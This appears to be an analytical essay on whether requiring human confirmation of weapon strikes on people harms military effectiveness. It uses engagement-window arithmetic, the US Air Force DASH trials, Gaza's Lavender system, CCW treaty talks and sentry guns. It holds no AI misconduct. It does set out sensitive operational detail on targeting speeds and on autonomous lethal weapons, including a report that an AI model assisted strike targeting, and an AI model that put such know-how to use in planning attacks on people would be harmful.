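# Military-effectiveness objections to requiring human confirmation of strikes on people

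## What a confirmation rule requires, and of which strikes

A confirmation rule requires a human operator to approve a strike on a person before a weapon may carry it out. The idea comes from the long international argument over autonomous weapons. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) describes these as weapons that, once a person switches them on, pick their own targets and strike without anyone's approval. With a remotely operated drone, a person may make every decision about targets and force. A confirmation rule falls between the two, because software may search, sort and steer, but a human operator must decide whether to attack a particular person at that moment.

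Supporters of such rules usually make legal and moral arguments. Many critics respond on military grounds, arguing that a force that waits for an operator will fight worse than one that does not. The strength of this objection depends a good deal on exactly what the rule requires, which both sides often leave vague.

### One drone, four arrangements

A loitering drone carries a warhead and circles over an area until it finds a target. Suppose its camera picks up three men at a treeline, and its software classifies all three as armed.

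Under a confirmation rule, the drone sends a picture of the target to an operator and keeps circling while the operator reviews it and approves or declines the strike. If nobody answers, the drone does not attack. After approval, the software may still fly the last stretch on its own, which engineers call terminal guidance, because the rule covers only the choice of target.

Under a veto (often called "human on the loop"), the operator sees the same picture, on a screen that might look almost identical, but the drone strikes unless the operator stops it in time. If the operator doesn't respond because they are distracted, overloaded or cut off, the drone kills the three men, whereas under a confirmation rule it would not strike.

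Advance authorisation moves the human decision earlier. For example, a commander might at noon approve strikes on armed men inside a marked square of forest until six o'clock, leaving the drone to pick the individuals. The commander has made a real decision about the place, time limit and type of target, but nobody looks at the individual men before the drone attacks. Armies already delegate to people in a similar way under mission command, in which a leader sets the intent and the acceptable risk and leaves local decisions to subordinates. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that people's role over military robots is similarly moving from control to command, although they consider several principles of mission command only partly applicable to machines.

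Full autonomy drops even the later limits. Once someone has activated the drone, it selects and engages targets with no further human action.

Diplomats have drawn the main boundary in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The draft from its group of governmental experts, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), characterises a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A system stays in that category even if a human sets the parameters of the target. According to a United Nations transcript of the experts' September 2026 meeting, the chair likewise said that a system still counts as autonomous if it determines which objects to engage within a class. So the drone is still an autonomous weapon when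 the commander approves "armed men in this square" at noon. A drone under a veto seems to be one too, since it can complete the strike while the operator does nothing.

The US Department of Defense uses much the same test in its Directive 3000.09, under which the system can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". Hepworth and colleagues call this the most commonly cited definition, but there is still no universally accepted standard for deciding whether a given weapon qualifies. The most relevant wording for a confirmation rule is older and comes from Article 36, a British non-profit that works for public scrutiny of weapons. It wrote in a November 2019 policy note that autonomous weapons apply force "without human evaluation of the sensor data prior to force application". The confirmation rule is very nearly the reverse of this, since it requires a person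 to evaluate what the drone's camera shows before the drone strikes.

### Per person, per group or per attack

That leaves open how much a single approval may cover. A strict version of the rule would require three approvals at the treeline, one for each man. Group confirmation would require one approval for all three, as long as the operator has seen them all. A still looser version would require one approval per attack. Article 36 notes that most commentators on the law of war accept that one attack may include a series of applications of force, with several targets and several weapons. One decision about twenty drones and a whole stretch of forest might therefore satisfy a treaty that required human approval of "each attack".

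At that end the rule starts to become advance authorisation. A sensible way to prevent this is to require that the operator have the actual targets in view when approving the strike, and not just a description of targets that the drone may find later. If the operator approves a strike on three men and a fourth then walks out of the trees, striking the fourth requires a separate approval.

The military objections weigh much more heavily on some of these versions than on others. Suppose each approval takes ten seconds, a figure chosen only for illustration. For the three men, one operator would need thirty seconds under the per-person rule and ten under group confirmation. If fifty drones each found three men at the same moment and one operator had to deal with all of them, the per-person rule would require 150 approvals, which would take 25 minutes. Group confirmation would require 50, which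 would take a little over eight minutes. The per-attack rule could in principle require only one approval, though no one could examine 150 people in ten seconds.

The objection from numbers is strongest against the per-person rule. The objection from speed applies almost equally to every version when the target is a lone man, because someone still has to look at him once. The more delay a version causes, the greater the handicap against an enemy with no such rule.

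Under the looser versions, the operator pays less attention to each person. If the operator looks at the group of three once for ten seconds, each man gets about three seconds. One of them may be a farmer with a shotgun, and another may be raising his hands. Article 36 holds that detecting a firearm, even together with data on clothing, gestures, height or location, is not enough to count the person carrying it as a valid target. When there is doubt, the law presumes that a person is protected. A rule so loose that the operator cannot notice such doubt would be easy for an army to accept but would do little to protect the people at the treeline.

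### Strikes on people and strikes on things

The rule covers anti-personnel strikes, meaning strikes intended to hit one or more people. It does not cover strikes on vehicles, munitions or structures. The most careful recent attempt to put this distinction into legal language is the *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile otherwise represents persons. A target profile is the pattern of shape, heat, movement or other sensor data that the software has to match before it strikes.

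There are precedents for rules that depend on whether the target is a person. Article 36 lists the rules on exploding bullets, blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines and the use of incendiary weapons against people. It also cites a German army paper of October 2019, which singled out autonomous weapons primarily intended for use against persons and left aside those intended for use against projectiles, aerial vehicles, tanks or ships.

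A crewed tank is the first hard case for the distinction between anti-personnel and anti-materiel strikes. A drone that destroys the tank will probably kill the people inside, as everybody involved knows. But the software searches for a tank and the attacker wants to destroy the tank, so the strike is anti-materiel and needs no confirmation under the rule. The ICRC, in a passage that Article 36 quotes, points out that some anti-materiel weapons kill people in or near the objects they hit. The rule therefore depends on what the weapon searches for, not on how many people die. One reason to accept this is that a tank is much harder to confuse with something civilian than a man with a rifle is.

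A field gun and its crew are harder to separate. If the drone's target profile is the gun, the strike is anti-materiel even when the blast kills five gunners. If the drone follows the gunners as they run for a trench, the strike is anti-personnel, even if it uses the same warhead and lands only thirty metres away. An attacker who wants to kill the crew could therefore program the drone to look for the gun and get most of the same result without human confirmation. No wording of the rule will fully close this loophole, but it works only while the crew stay close to the gun.

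A strike on soldiers riding motorcycles should count as a strike on people. A motorcycle is not a military object in itself, and an attacker who strikes one during an assault is targeting the riders. A state might still give a weapon a target profile for motorcycles and claim that it was targeting vehicles. But Article 36 says such weapons find people through contours, features, gestures and similar "proxy indicators", and a moving motorcycle is a proxy indicator for a rider. Even if the motorcycle were the target, the ICRC's second proposal would exclude it, because it would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. To explain this restriction, the ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and returns to civilian use before the strike arrives, and motorcycles change hands at least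 as easily.

The last case is an incoming drone whose pilot is several kilometres away. Shooting it down is a strike on a munition or an aircraft with nobody on board, so the confirmation rule does not apply, however many drones arrive at once. A strike on the pilot in his dugout would be anti-personnel and would need an operator's approval.

Armed forces already use autonomous weapons against materiel such as missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Reports disagree about whether fully autonomous lethal weapons are in use. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* cites experts who see no evidence of it yet, while activists in an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to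 more talks* (2026), say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflict zones. The disagreement is probably partly about definitions, and outsiders cannot fully settle it because, as A News notes, public information does not always show how far a human took part in a particular attack.

### Who asks for what

The ICRC wants states to go beyond a confirmation rule and prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target people. It finds it difficult to picture a realistic combat situation in which using such weapons would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. It is concerned about civilians and about soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. It adds that police might adopt these weapons and that armed groups and criminals might acquire them.

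Article 36 argues for the same prohibition but says that it is not enough on its own. Many of its concerns, such as accountability, also apply to weapons aimed at objects, although it accepts that such weapons may be justifiable in limited circumstances. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations, wants to prohibit both systems that target people and systems that humans cannot meaningfully control.

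Others would accept a weapon that finds people on its own, as long as an operator confirms each strike. This position is closer to the ICRC's than it sounds, because the ICRC's ban applies only to autonomous weapons. A drone that cannot attack the three men until someone approves is not autonomous as the experts' draft defines the term. The two positions differ on a drone built with a switch that lets it strike people without confirmation, but whose owner promises to use it only with confirmation. A rule about use would permit that drone, while the ICRC's wording, which covers weapons "designed or used" to target persons, would apparently forbid it.

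US and UK policy ask for less than a general confirmation rule. Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The British defence minister Luke Pollard promises "context-appropriate human involvement" together with legal, safety and control safeguards, according to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*. Under either wording, a commander could require confirmation near a village but rely on advance authorisation at the front, and call both appropriate. The UN experts have moved the same way, and now speak of "context-appropriate human judgement and control" rather than meaningful human control, according to Hepworth and colleagues.

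### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States could have settled some of this in Geneva, at the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but they mostly put it off. The experts' text before them contained no prohibition on targeting people. Three weeks earlier, on 29 October, 163 states had voted at the UN General Assembly for a resolution that called for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Five voted against (the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus) and nine abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The 163 states voted to negotiate rules of some kind, which does not mean that they all support a confirmation rule.

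The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on rules that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, which the United States, Russia and Israel opposed. The United States had offered a five-year process towards non-binding guidelines instead. The conference's president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate".

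The conference ended on 21 November with a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. The expert group is to develop the text and recommend its legal status, and a binding protocol remains an option, A News reports. Britain, which had earlier thought existing law sufficient, joined the consensus. The ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity.

### The objections and the reply

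The states that hold or build these weapons do not want to be bound by a confirmation rule, and the military case against such a rule consists of three claims.

1. Confirmation costs time that soldiers do not have, because the engagement window (the time between detecting a target and losing the chance to strike it, or being struck by it) is often shorter than an operator needs.
2. Confirmation fails against large numbers, whether in a saturation attack, which brings more simultaneous threats than a defender can handle one by one, or in the control of a swarm, many uncrewed systems that coordinate and act as a group.
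3. A state that binds itself to confirmation fights at a disadvantage against an enemy that does not.

Defenders of the rule reply that a strike on a person is rarely so urgent that an operator cannot approve it first.

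## How much time confirmation takes

*Out of the Loop* (2013), by Schmitt and Thurnher, two lawyers at the US Naval War College, is one of the strongest statements of the speed objection. They expected that combat might become so fast that human operators "will simply be unable to keep up". They concluded that a force without fully autonomous weapons would inevitably operate outside its enemy's "OODA loop" and give up the initiative. The OODA loop is the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In theory, whoever completes it faster keeps the other side reacting to events that are already out of date. Schmitt and Thurnher also repeated a warning from Thomas Adams, a retired US Army colonel, that advanced weapons may "create an environment too complex for humans to direct". Adams gave that warning in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (2001), before most of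 the technology existed.

Schmitt and Thurnher move rather quickly from saying that combat "may" become too fast for humans to concluding that a disadvantage will "inevitably" follow. They were also forecasting, since by their own account no fully autonomous weapon had yet moved beyond the design stage. The fast systems they could point to in 2013 were Aegis, Patriot, Iron Dome and the Phalanx gun on warships, all of which shoot at incoming missiles or rockets and so would be unaffected by a confirmation rule for strikes on people.

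The objection also contains two claims that are easily confused. One is that a particular strike comes too late because the drone waited for an operator. The other is that a whole force works too slowly because a person must confirm each strike. The claims need different evidence because they have different remedies. Adding a second operator doubles the number of approvals a unit can give in an hour, but it doesn't speed up the approval of a strike on a target who is about to reach a doorway.

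### From detection to impact

A strike on a person takes several steps, and confirmation is only one of them.

1. A sensor picks something up.
2. Software or an analyst works out what it is and exactly where it is, often by comparing several sensors.
3. Someone, or some program, chooses a weapon and a way to get it there.
4. An operator looks at the target and approves or declines the strike.
5. The weapon travels to the target and hits it.

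Armies usually add a last step, in which they check the result and decide whether to strike again.

Every step except the fourth takes time whether or not there is a confirmation rule. In large operations, the second step is often the slowest. Davidovic, in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), calls the processing, analysis and fusion of data a central bottleneck on battlefield speed, because drones, satellites and intercepted communications produce more material than people can sort. US Air Force trials showed that the third step can take a trained crew a quarter of an hour. The time needed for the fifth step depends on distance. A small drone flying at, say, 30 metres per second needs 40 seconds to cover 1,200 metres.

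How long the fourth step takes depends a good deal on who has to approve. An operator who already has the camera picture can answer in seconds, but a request sent up to a brigade headquarters may wait many minutes. A confirmation rule requires only the operator's approval. In *A Human-Centric Framework* (2026), a monograph from the US Army War College, Deveraux warns against keeping authority to release autonomous weapons at unnecessarily high levels, and this advice also applies to a force that confirms every strike. He objects to rules about the final moments mainly because he thinks the debate focuses too much on what an operator can do after activating a weapon, when most of the human judgement goes into planning the mission and setting its limits. In the terms used here, he prefers advance authorisation.

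Confirmation can also overlap with other steps, so the time an operator spends looking doesn't necessarily delay the strike. Suppose the drone sends a picture and starts its approach as soon as its software finds a target. If the operator approves after ten seconds, the drone is still 900 metres away, and the strike lands when it would have landed with no operator. The drone only has to be able to break off if the operator says no or doesn't answer. However, people may hear the drone coming and scatter, and an operator who approves when the drone is 1,200 metres away sees less than one who waits for a closer picture. Overlapping also doesn't work when the drone is already overhead, because there is hardly any flight left.

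### When the delay loses a strike

Suppose that the machine alone needs *m* seconds from detection to impact, and that confirmation adds a delay of *c* seconds. Call the engagement window *w*. Without an operator the strike succeeds, as far as timing goes, if *w* is at least *m*. With an operator it succeeds if *w* is at least *m* + *c*. Confirmation therefore loses the strikes for which

*m* ≤ *w* < *m* + *c*

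and no others. If the window is shorter than *m*, the drone would have been too late anyway. If it is *m* + *c* or longer, the confirmed strike still arrives in time.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a drone takes 40 seconds to strike a person after detecting them, and that confirmation adds ten seconds. Of 100 people the drone detects, 20 take cover within 40 seconds, six do so between 40 and 50 seconds, and 74 stay exposed for longer. The drone can hit 80 of them on its own and 74 with confirmation, so the rule prevents six of the 80 strikes, or 7.5%. If confirmation instead added a full minute, and another 14 people took cover between 50 and 100 seconds, the rule would prevent 20 of the 80 strikes, or 25%.

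The number of strikes lost to confirmation depends on how many windows end between *m* and *m* + *c*, so it isn't enough to know that confirmation takes ten seconds or that windows are short on average. A simple model for estimating the loss assumes that a target is equally likely to disappear in any given second, no matter how long it has been in view. If the average window is *T* seconds, confirmation loses a share of 1 − e^(−*c*/*T*) of the strikes that the machine could have made alone. This share doesn't depend on the machine's own time *m*, because a target that has been in view for *m* seconds is as likely to stay for another *c* seconds as one that has just appeared.

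| Average window | Confirmation adds 10 s | Adds 20 s | Adds 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 63% lost | 86% | over 99% |
| 1 minute | 15% | 28% | 63% |
| 5 minutes | 3% | 6% | 18% |
| 30 minutes | 0.6% | 1% | 3% |

The figures are calculated from the assumption, not taken from battlefield data. Real windows are less uniform. A soldier sprinting across a road is exposed for a few seconds, while a man in a dugout may be there all night. Still, the table makes it fairly clear that the disagreement is about which rows most strikes on people belong in. Someone who thinks they belong in the top row will find a confirmation rule crippling, while someone who thinks they belong in the bottom two will see little problem with it.

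The formula treats every lost strike alike, though the consequences can differ greatly. A man who slips behind a wall may come out again ten minutes later, so the strike is only delayed. But if he was about to fire an anti-tank missile, a crew may die because of the delay.

As machines get faster, as Schmitt and Thurnher expected, the operator takes up a growing share of the total time and so looks increasingly like the obstacle. With *m* at 40 seconds and *c* at ten, confirmation takes a fifth of the total, and if *m* falls to five seconds, it takes two thirds. But the force that confirms has also improved, since it now needs 15 seconds instead of 50 and can hit people it would previously have missed. Faster machines harm it only if they also shorten the windows, for instance because an enemy drone finds and strikes the force's soldiers sooner. That seems to me the more serious version of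 the worry, and it depends on what the enemy does with its speed.

### What the US Air Force timed

The best-known recent measurements come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments that held three rounds in 2025. In the second round, crews chose weapons for targets that had already been identified. Six company teams and one military team watched crews do this unaided, built software to help them, and then compared crews with and without it. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and was about as accurate as people.

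Major General Robert Claude, who took part, gave a more cautious account in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software produced ten options in roughly eight seconds, while the operators produced three in 16 minutes. But not all of the software's options were workable. One kind of mistake was picking a weapon with an infrared sensor when the weather was too cloudy for it. Claude expected that humans would have to check the options for the foreseeable future.

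In the third round, US, Canadian and British operators planned more complicated operations, such as a bomber attack that needs refuelling, surveillance and the suppression of air defences. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an article from the Air Force's public affairs staff, reports that the software produced plans in under a minute, while people typically took around 19 minutes. The best software produced viable plans 97% of the time, compared with 48% for the humans. The viability comparison somewhat favours the software because it sets the best of several tools against ordinary human performance, and it comes from the organisation that ran the trial.

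If a person spends a full minute checking the software's answer in the second round, the total rises from eight seconds to 68. The check takes up 88% of that time, so a critic can fairly call it the bottleneck. But the crew working alone needed 960 seconds. The check uses only 60 of the 952 seconds that the software saved, and the crew is still about 14 times faster than it was without the software. Whether the bottleneck or the speedup matters depends on whether the enemy also has the software and skips the check.

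The time confirmation takes depends more on the number of strikes than on the number of options. Two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour. Nobody could review that many solutions in an hour, but a commander with 20 targets needs to approve only about 20 strikes.

DASH timed planning, however, and the published accounts give no separate figure for approval. They also say little about a lone drone over a treeline, where there is only one weapon and almost nothing to plan. The most quoted figure for approval comes from the war in Gaza. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) recounts that an Israeli intelligence officer told the magazines +972 and Local Call he spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant. Israel disputes the magazines' account of how it used the system. The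 officer said that he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval", so 20 seconds is a poor guide to how long a careful check takes. He was also working through a list of names, which is a different task from looking at a live picture of three men and deciding whether one of them is surrendering.

### Whether approvals slow down a whole force

Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, give the fullest defence of the force-wide claim in an essay. They compare the officer who must approve a machine's recommendations to Lucille Ball in a chocolate factory, wrapping sweets on a conveyor belt that keeps speeding up until she stuffs them into her hat. They argue that even minor delays will disrupt coordination between large numbers of sensors and weapons, and that the delays will compound because each late decision makes the following ones more outdated. They expect officers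 to cope by bundling decisions, accepting whatever the software recommends, or quietly changing its settings so that it prompts them less often.

Their psychology is plausible, and the Lavender officer's testimony, which they quote, fits it well. But they don't measure any delays, and delays compound only under certain conditions. Suppose a target turns up every eight seconds and one operator needs ten seconds for each. In an hour 450 targets arrive and the operator deals with 360. Ninety are left waiting, and the next one in line has to wait a quarter of an hour for an answer. That is the conveyor belt. With a second operator, the unit can handle 720 an hour, the queue doesn't build up, and each strike is about ten seconds late instead of fifteen minutes. (This assumes a steady stream. Many targets at the same instant are a harder problem.)

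Delays also add up when nobody can choose the next target before seeing the result of the last strike. If an assault needs five such strikes and each takes ten seconds to approve, the approvals delay the assault by 50 seconds. Extra operators would not help much. Most strikes in a long campaign probably don't depend on each other this closely, but some of the most important ones may.

Israel's targeting figures from Gaza give a rough idea of how many officers a busy force would need to confirm strikes. Former military chief Aviv Kochavi said that an AI-assisted system raised the production of targets there from 50 a year to 100 a day during the May 2021 operation. The military says that an authorised officer still had to approve the system's suggestions. Kochavi was counting targets, not strikes, but if his figures are right, the earlier limit was finding and preparing targets, and requiring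 approval did not prevent an enormous increase. Even at 20 minutes per target, approving 100 targets a day would take about 33 hours of work, slightly more than four officers could do in eight-hour shifts.

The US campaign against Iran in 2026 was larger. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from Anthropic's Claude model and Project Maven, a targeting system led by the company Palantir, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026). That is one target every 86 seconds. If each had needed ten minutes of an officer's attention, the total would have been 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 21 people. In practice, officers could spread the work over a longer period. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* quotes a Bloomberg investigation which found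 that staff matched sites from an existing library and reassessed more than a thousand potential targets within days, where earlier wars had taken weeks or months. The sites were places such as buildings, airfields and bases, so a rule about strikes on people would have covered few of them, but the example is still useful for showing how many approvals a very fast campaign against a large country could require.

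This reply has limits. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that keeping people in the loop takes a lot of them, and cite an estimate of at least 55 to operate one Predator drone. But most of those people fly the aircraft, repair it or study its pictures, and requiring someone to approve strikes adds few more. Hill and Gerras make a better point about emergencies, when "it's hard to find a helping hand when everyone needs help". A unit with enough operators for an average day will run short on the worst day, when waiting is most dangerous. Spare operators are expensive, and an army that is short of soldiers has to take them from other jobs.

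The other remedy is to prepare each decision faster, so that the operator receives a located target, a suitable weapon and a clear picture together. Britain is pursuing this through its Asgard programme, announced in October 2024, which is meant to help the army find and strike targets faster and farther away. The Ministry of Defence says that more than £1 billion backs the programme. In January 2026 the ministry named 26 companies that will build software for Asgard over four years, under a framework that concentrates on the "Decide" part of the sequence from sensing to striking. It describes the software as decision support for personnel.

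Asgard's wider counterpart is the Digital Targeting Web, which is supposed to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across all the British armed forces. The government has promised a first working version in 2026 and the web itself in 2027. Its planners want Britain to "sense, understand, decide, effect and assess at a pace that overwhelms adversaries" by 2030, according to *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a paper from the London defence institute RUSI. The paper makes eight main recommendations for getting there, on matters such as budgets, common technical standards, a shortage of digital skills and exercises at a realistic scale. None of them is to remove human approval. This suggests that a British force could become much faster before the operator's ten seconds became its main problem.

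This is only limited reassurance for supporters of confirmation, because faster preparation can weaken the check it is supposed to serve. Chris Cole, the director of the campaign group Drone Wars UK, told Computer Weekly that speeding up targeting decisions "significantly erodes human oversight and accountability". Davidovic argues more specifically that when software agents built on language models decide which sensors to consult and how to reconcile conflicting reports, much of the judgement has already happened by the time a person sees the result. The operator may still have ten seconds to look at the picture on the screen, but no practical way to find out what the software left out of it.

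## Which strikes on people cannot wait for an operator

Waiting for an operator to confirm a strike makes it too late only if the target disappears or does his damage in the meantime. Defenders of a confirmation rule think this seldom happens when the target is a person.

1. A weapon needs full autonomy only where the engagement window is too short for an operator to confirm the strike.
2. People move and act at human speed, unlike missiles.
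3. So strikes on people rarely need full autonomy.

The best-known version of this argument comes from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon working group that drafted Directive 3000.09 and later wrote *Army of None*. He argues that the usual reasons for removing the operator, speed and lost communications, "don't generally apply when targeting people". A warship's Aegis system may face salvos of fast missiles, but he estimates that keeping a human in the loop for a South Korean sentry gun would add half a second, which he calls marginal.

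He made the same point to Metis, a research institute at the German military's university in Munich, in *What degree of human involvement should there be* (2021): "it doesn't take humans that much time to identify a target and verify it." His example was special operations soldiers who enter a room and decide in a split second whether to shoot, though he said they don't always get it right. He also said that people can recognise an enemy soldier almost at once but need longer to weigh the likely harm to civilians, and that commanders can settle part of that judgement beforehand in the rules of engagement.

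Scharre is not campaigning for a treaty. In the same interview, he doubted that the United States would accept a binding one and granted that full autonomy has some operational benefits. But his figure of half a second probably favors his own side too much. An operator can press a button in that time but will usually need longer to notice a raised hand, so a ten-second check is a fairer test.

### Human speed and missile speed

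The first premise leaves out communication failures. In Harvard International Review's *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre gives speed and unreliable radio links as two compelling reasons to remove the human entirely. An unreliable link can make confirmation impossible however long the window is, so the argument works only while the weapon has a working link to its operator.

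The second premise is right about movement. Active protection systems shoot down rockets and missiles just before they hit an armoured vehicle. They have so little time that all 17 models surveyed in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, complete the whole process without human approval. A system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the missile was fired from at least 400 metres away. Britain's Rapier air defence system took six seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile, so a ten-second check would have more than doubled its reaction time.

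If an operator studies a picture for ten seconds, a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers three kilometres in that time, while a soldier running at five metres per second covers 50 metres.

Scharre thinks that even robots fighting one another would be limited in this way. In *Army of None*, a Carnegie Council talk from May 2018, he said that physics would keep their clashes to speeds "that humans could begin to react to", whereas programs in cyberspace may attack each other within milliseconds. His wording leaves open whether people would react in time.

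The premise is less convincing about how people act. A man may need half a minute to crawl to a rocket launcher, but he can fire it in an instant, and the rocket then travels as fast as any other. Scharre says of a rocket-propelled grenade that "there's no time for a human to be in the loop". A rule for strikes on people wouldn't require confirmation to intercept the grenade, because the grenade is a munition. It is harder to say whether an operator could have approved a strike on the man before he fired.

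Operators can sometimes confirm even strikes on incoming munitions. The American C-RAM gun shoots down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Scharre says in the Metis interview that its software weeds out false alarms and people check the target by eye. Guns of this type also have automatic modes for attacks that would overwhelm their crews. But if a crew can often check a mortar round before firing at it, an operator should usually have time to check a man walking across a field.

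### Seven cases against a ten-second check

The table below applies a ten-second check to several kinds of strikes on people. Most of the time windows are calculated from assumed distances and speeds. The figure for rushing infantry comes from US Army training, which teaches soldiers under fire to run in bursts of three to five seconds so that enemy gunners cannot track them. The figure for a shared room is based on the split-second decisions Scharre describes.

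| Strike | Assumed situation | Window | Does the check fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named individual under surveillance | A drone watches his house and car | Hours or days | Yes |
| Fleeting target about to enter a building | He is walking, 20 metres from the door | 14 seconds | Only if the drone is already close |
| Infantry crossing open ground | 300 metres at 3 metres per second | 100 seconds | Yes |
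| Infantry rushing between cover | One short sprint | 3 to 5 seconds | Not on the first rush |
| Sniper or rocket team about to fire | The gunner raises his launcher | A few seconds | Usually not |
| Enemy firing on troops at close range | Both sides are in one room | A second or less | No |
| Mass assault on a position | On foot, from 1,000 metres away | Five and a half minutes | Yes, at first |

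Strikes on named individuals can most easily wait for an operator, because they are planned and another ten seconds to confirm would make no difference. Planned strikes already involve many people. In Scharre's account of a cruise missile launch, some people plan the targets, others approve them for a list, a commander authorises the launch and somebody else may press the button.

Soldiers on a battlefield may have time to watch a person before deciding whether to shoot. Scharre told his Carnegie Council audience about a girl of five or six who came out with a couple of goats to look at his sniper team in Afghanistan. The soldiers watched her walk a long circle around them and report on them by radio. He believes that the laws of war would have allowed them to shoot her, that a machine programmed to follow those laws would have done so, and that shooting her would have been wrong. Nobody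 on the team suggested it. They had plenty of time to decide, and deciding faster would not have led to a better decision.

The margin is smaller for the man near the doorway. A drone 300 metres away that flies at 30 metres per second needs ten seconds to reach him, so without waiting for approval it arrives with four seconds to spare. If it waits ten seconds for approval before setting off, it arrives six seconds too late. It can still hit him if it approaches while the operator decides, but the approval then comes just as it reaches him. A drone 600 metres away needs 20 seconds and arrives too late even without an operator.

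This also matters for infantry who rush between cover. In five seconds the same drone can fly only 150 metres, so full autonomy won't help it catch a sprinting man further away than that. A rifle bullet crosses 300 metres in about half a second. The speed objection is therefore strongest for guns already pointing at the right place and drones already overhead.

Even with a gun, waiting for confirmation may mean missing only the chance to fire during the target's first rush. Suppose a soldier sprints for four seconds and drops behind a wall. The operator can study the recorded picture while the soldier lies there, and approve a strike before he gets up. The software may then fire as soon as he reappears, because the operator has already chosen him. This works only if the software can recognize him as the same man.

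Requiring confirmation is a handicap against a rocket team. If a gunner needs four seconds to aim and the operator needs ten to approve a strike, the gunner fires first. The defenders may still survive, because an active protection system can intercept the rocket without human approval. SIPRI notes that some of these systems, such as Israel's Trophy, can also calculate where the shot came from. An operator could then approve a strike before the gunner reloads, although the gunner might have fled by then. Soldiers have no comparable protection from a sniper's bullet. They often find a sniper only when he first fires, so a weapon that doesn't wait for confirmation might prevent his second shot but would rarely prevent the first.

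The objection is correct at very close range, but it applies to fewer weapons than one might expect. The rule doesn't affect a soldier who shoots an attacker with a rifle, because he has made the decision himself, but it does affect an armed robot that enters the room ahead of him. If a remote operator takes even two seconds to confirm a shot, that may be too late to save the robot or anyone just behind it. Removing the operator would help only if the software could tell an attacker from a hostage in that time, which trained soldiers sometimes fail to do.

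A mass assault usually gives more warning. Attackers jogging at three metres per second take five and a half minutes to cover a kilometre, and motorcycles at 15 metres per second take a little over a minute. Scharre doubts that waves of attackers on foot are a strong argument for full autonomy, since they have not been an effective way to overwhelm a defended position since the invention of the machine gun. His doubt is reasonable, because people have always fired those machine guns. But joggers cover the last 100 metres in 33 seconds, which gives one operator time for only three ten-second checks.

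The argument holds for surveillance, slow movement in the open and the early part of an assault, but not for a gunner about to fire or fighting inside a room. How often a force faces those last two cases depends on its task. A unit that hunts commanders from the air may rarely face them, while soldiers in a trench might face them every day.

### Why sentry guns kept their operators

Sentry guns are a useful test case because they already point at the ground they guard and would gain more than most drones from firing without waiting for an operator. SIPRI describes them as turrets that can automatically detect, track and potentially engage targets. They resemble the guns that defend ships from missiles, but they fire smaller rounds and armies usually use them against people.

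By 2017 the institute had found only three models. Samsung completed the SGR-A1 in South Korea in 2006, Israel's Rafael completed the Sentry Tech in 2007, and South Korea's DODAAM completed the Super aEgis II in 2010. Both countries began developing them to guard borders. Israel used the Sentry Tech along the edge of Gaza. South Korea tried out the SGR-A1 in Afghanistan and Iraq and had retired it by 2017. DODAAM reportedly sold the Super aEgis II to Qatar and the United Arab Emirates to protect air bases and other important sites.

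The South Korean guns were intended for the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas, and people often associate them with it. SIPRI says that neither model was ever fielded there, because the 1953 armistice bans weapons in the zone. But it also cites a 2010 *Stars and Stripes* article headlined "Machine gun-toting robots deployed on DMZ", and it does not explain the discrepancy.

Simon Parkin reported for the BBC in July 2015 that the first version of DODAAM's Super aEgis II could fire automatically, without an operator, but that customers asked for safeguards because they worried the gun might make a mistake. The company changed it so that an operator had to enter a password to unlock the gun and then give a manual command to shoot. The customers had asked DODAAM to remove an option that critics of confirmation consider essential.

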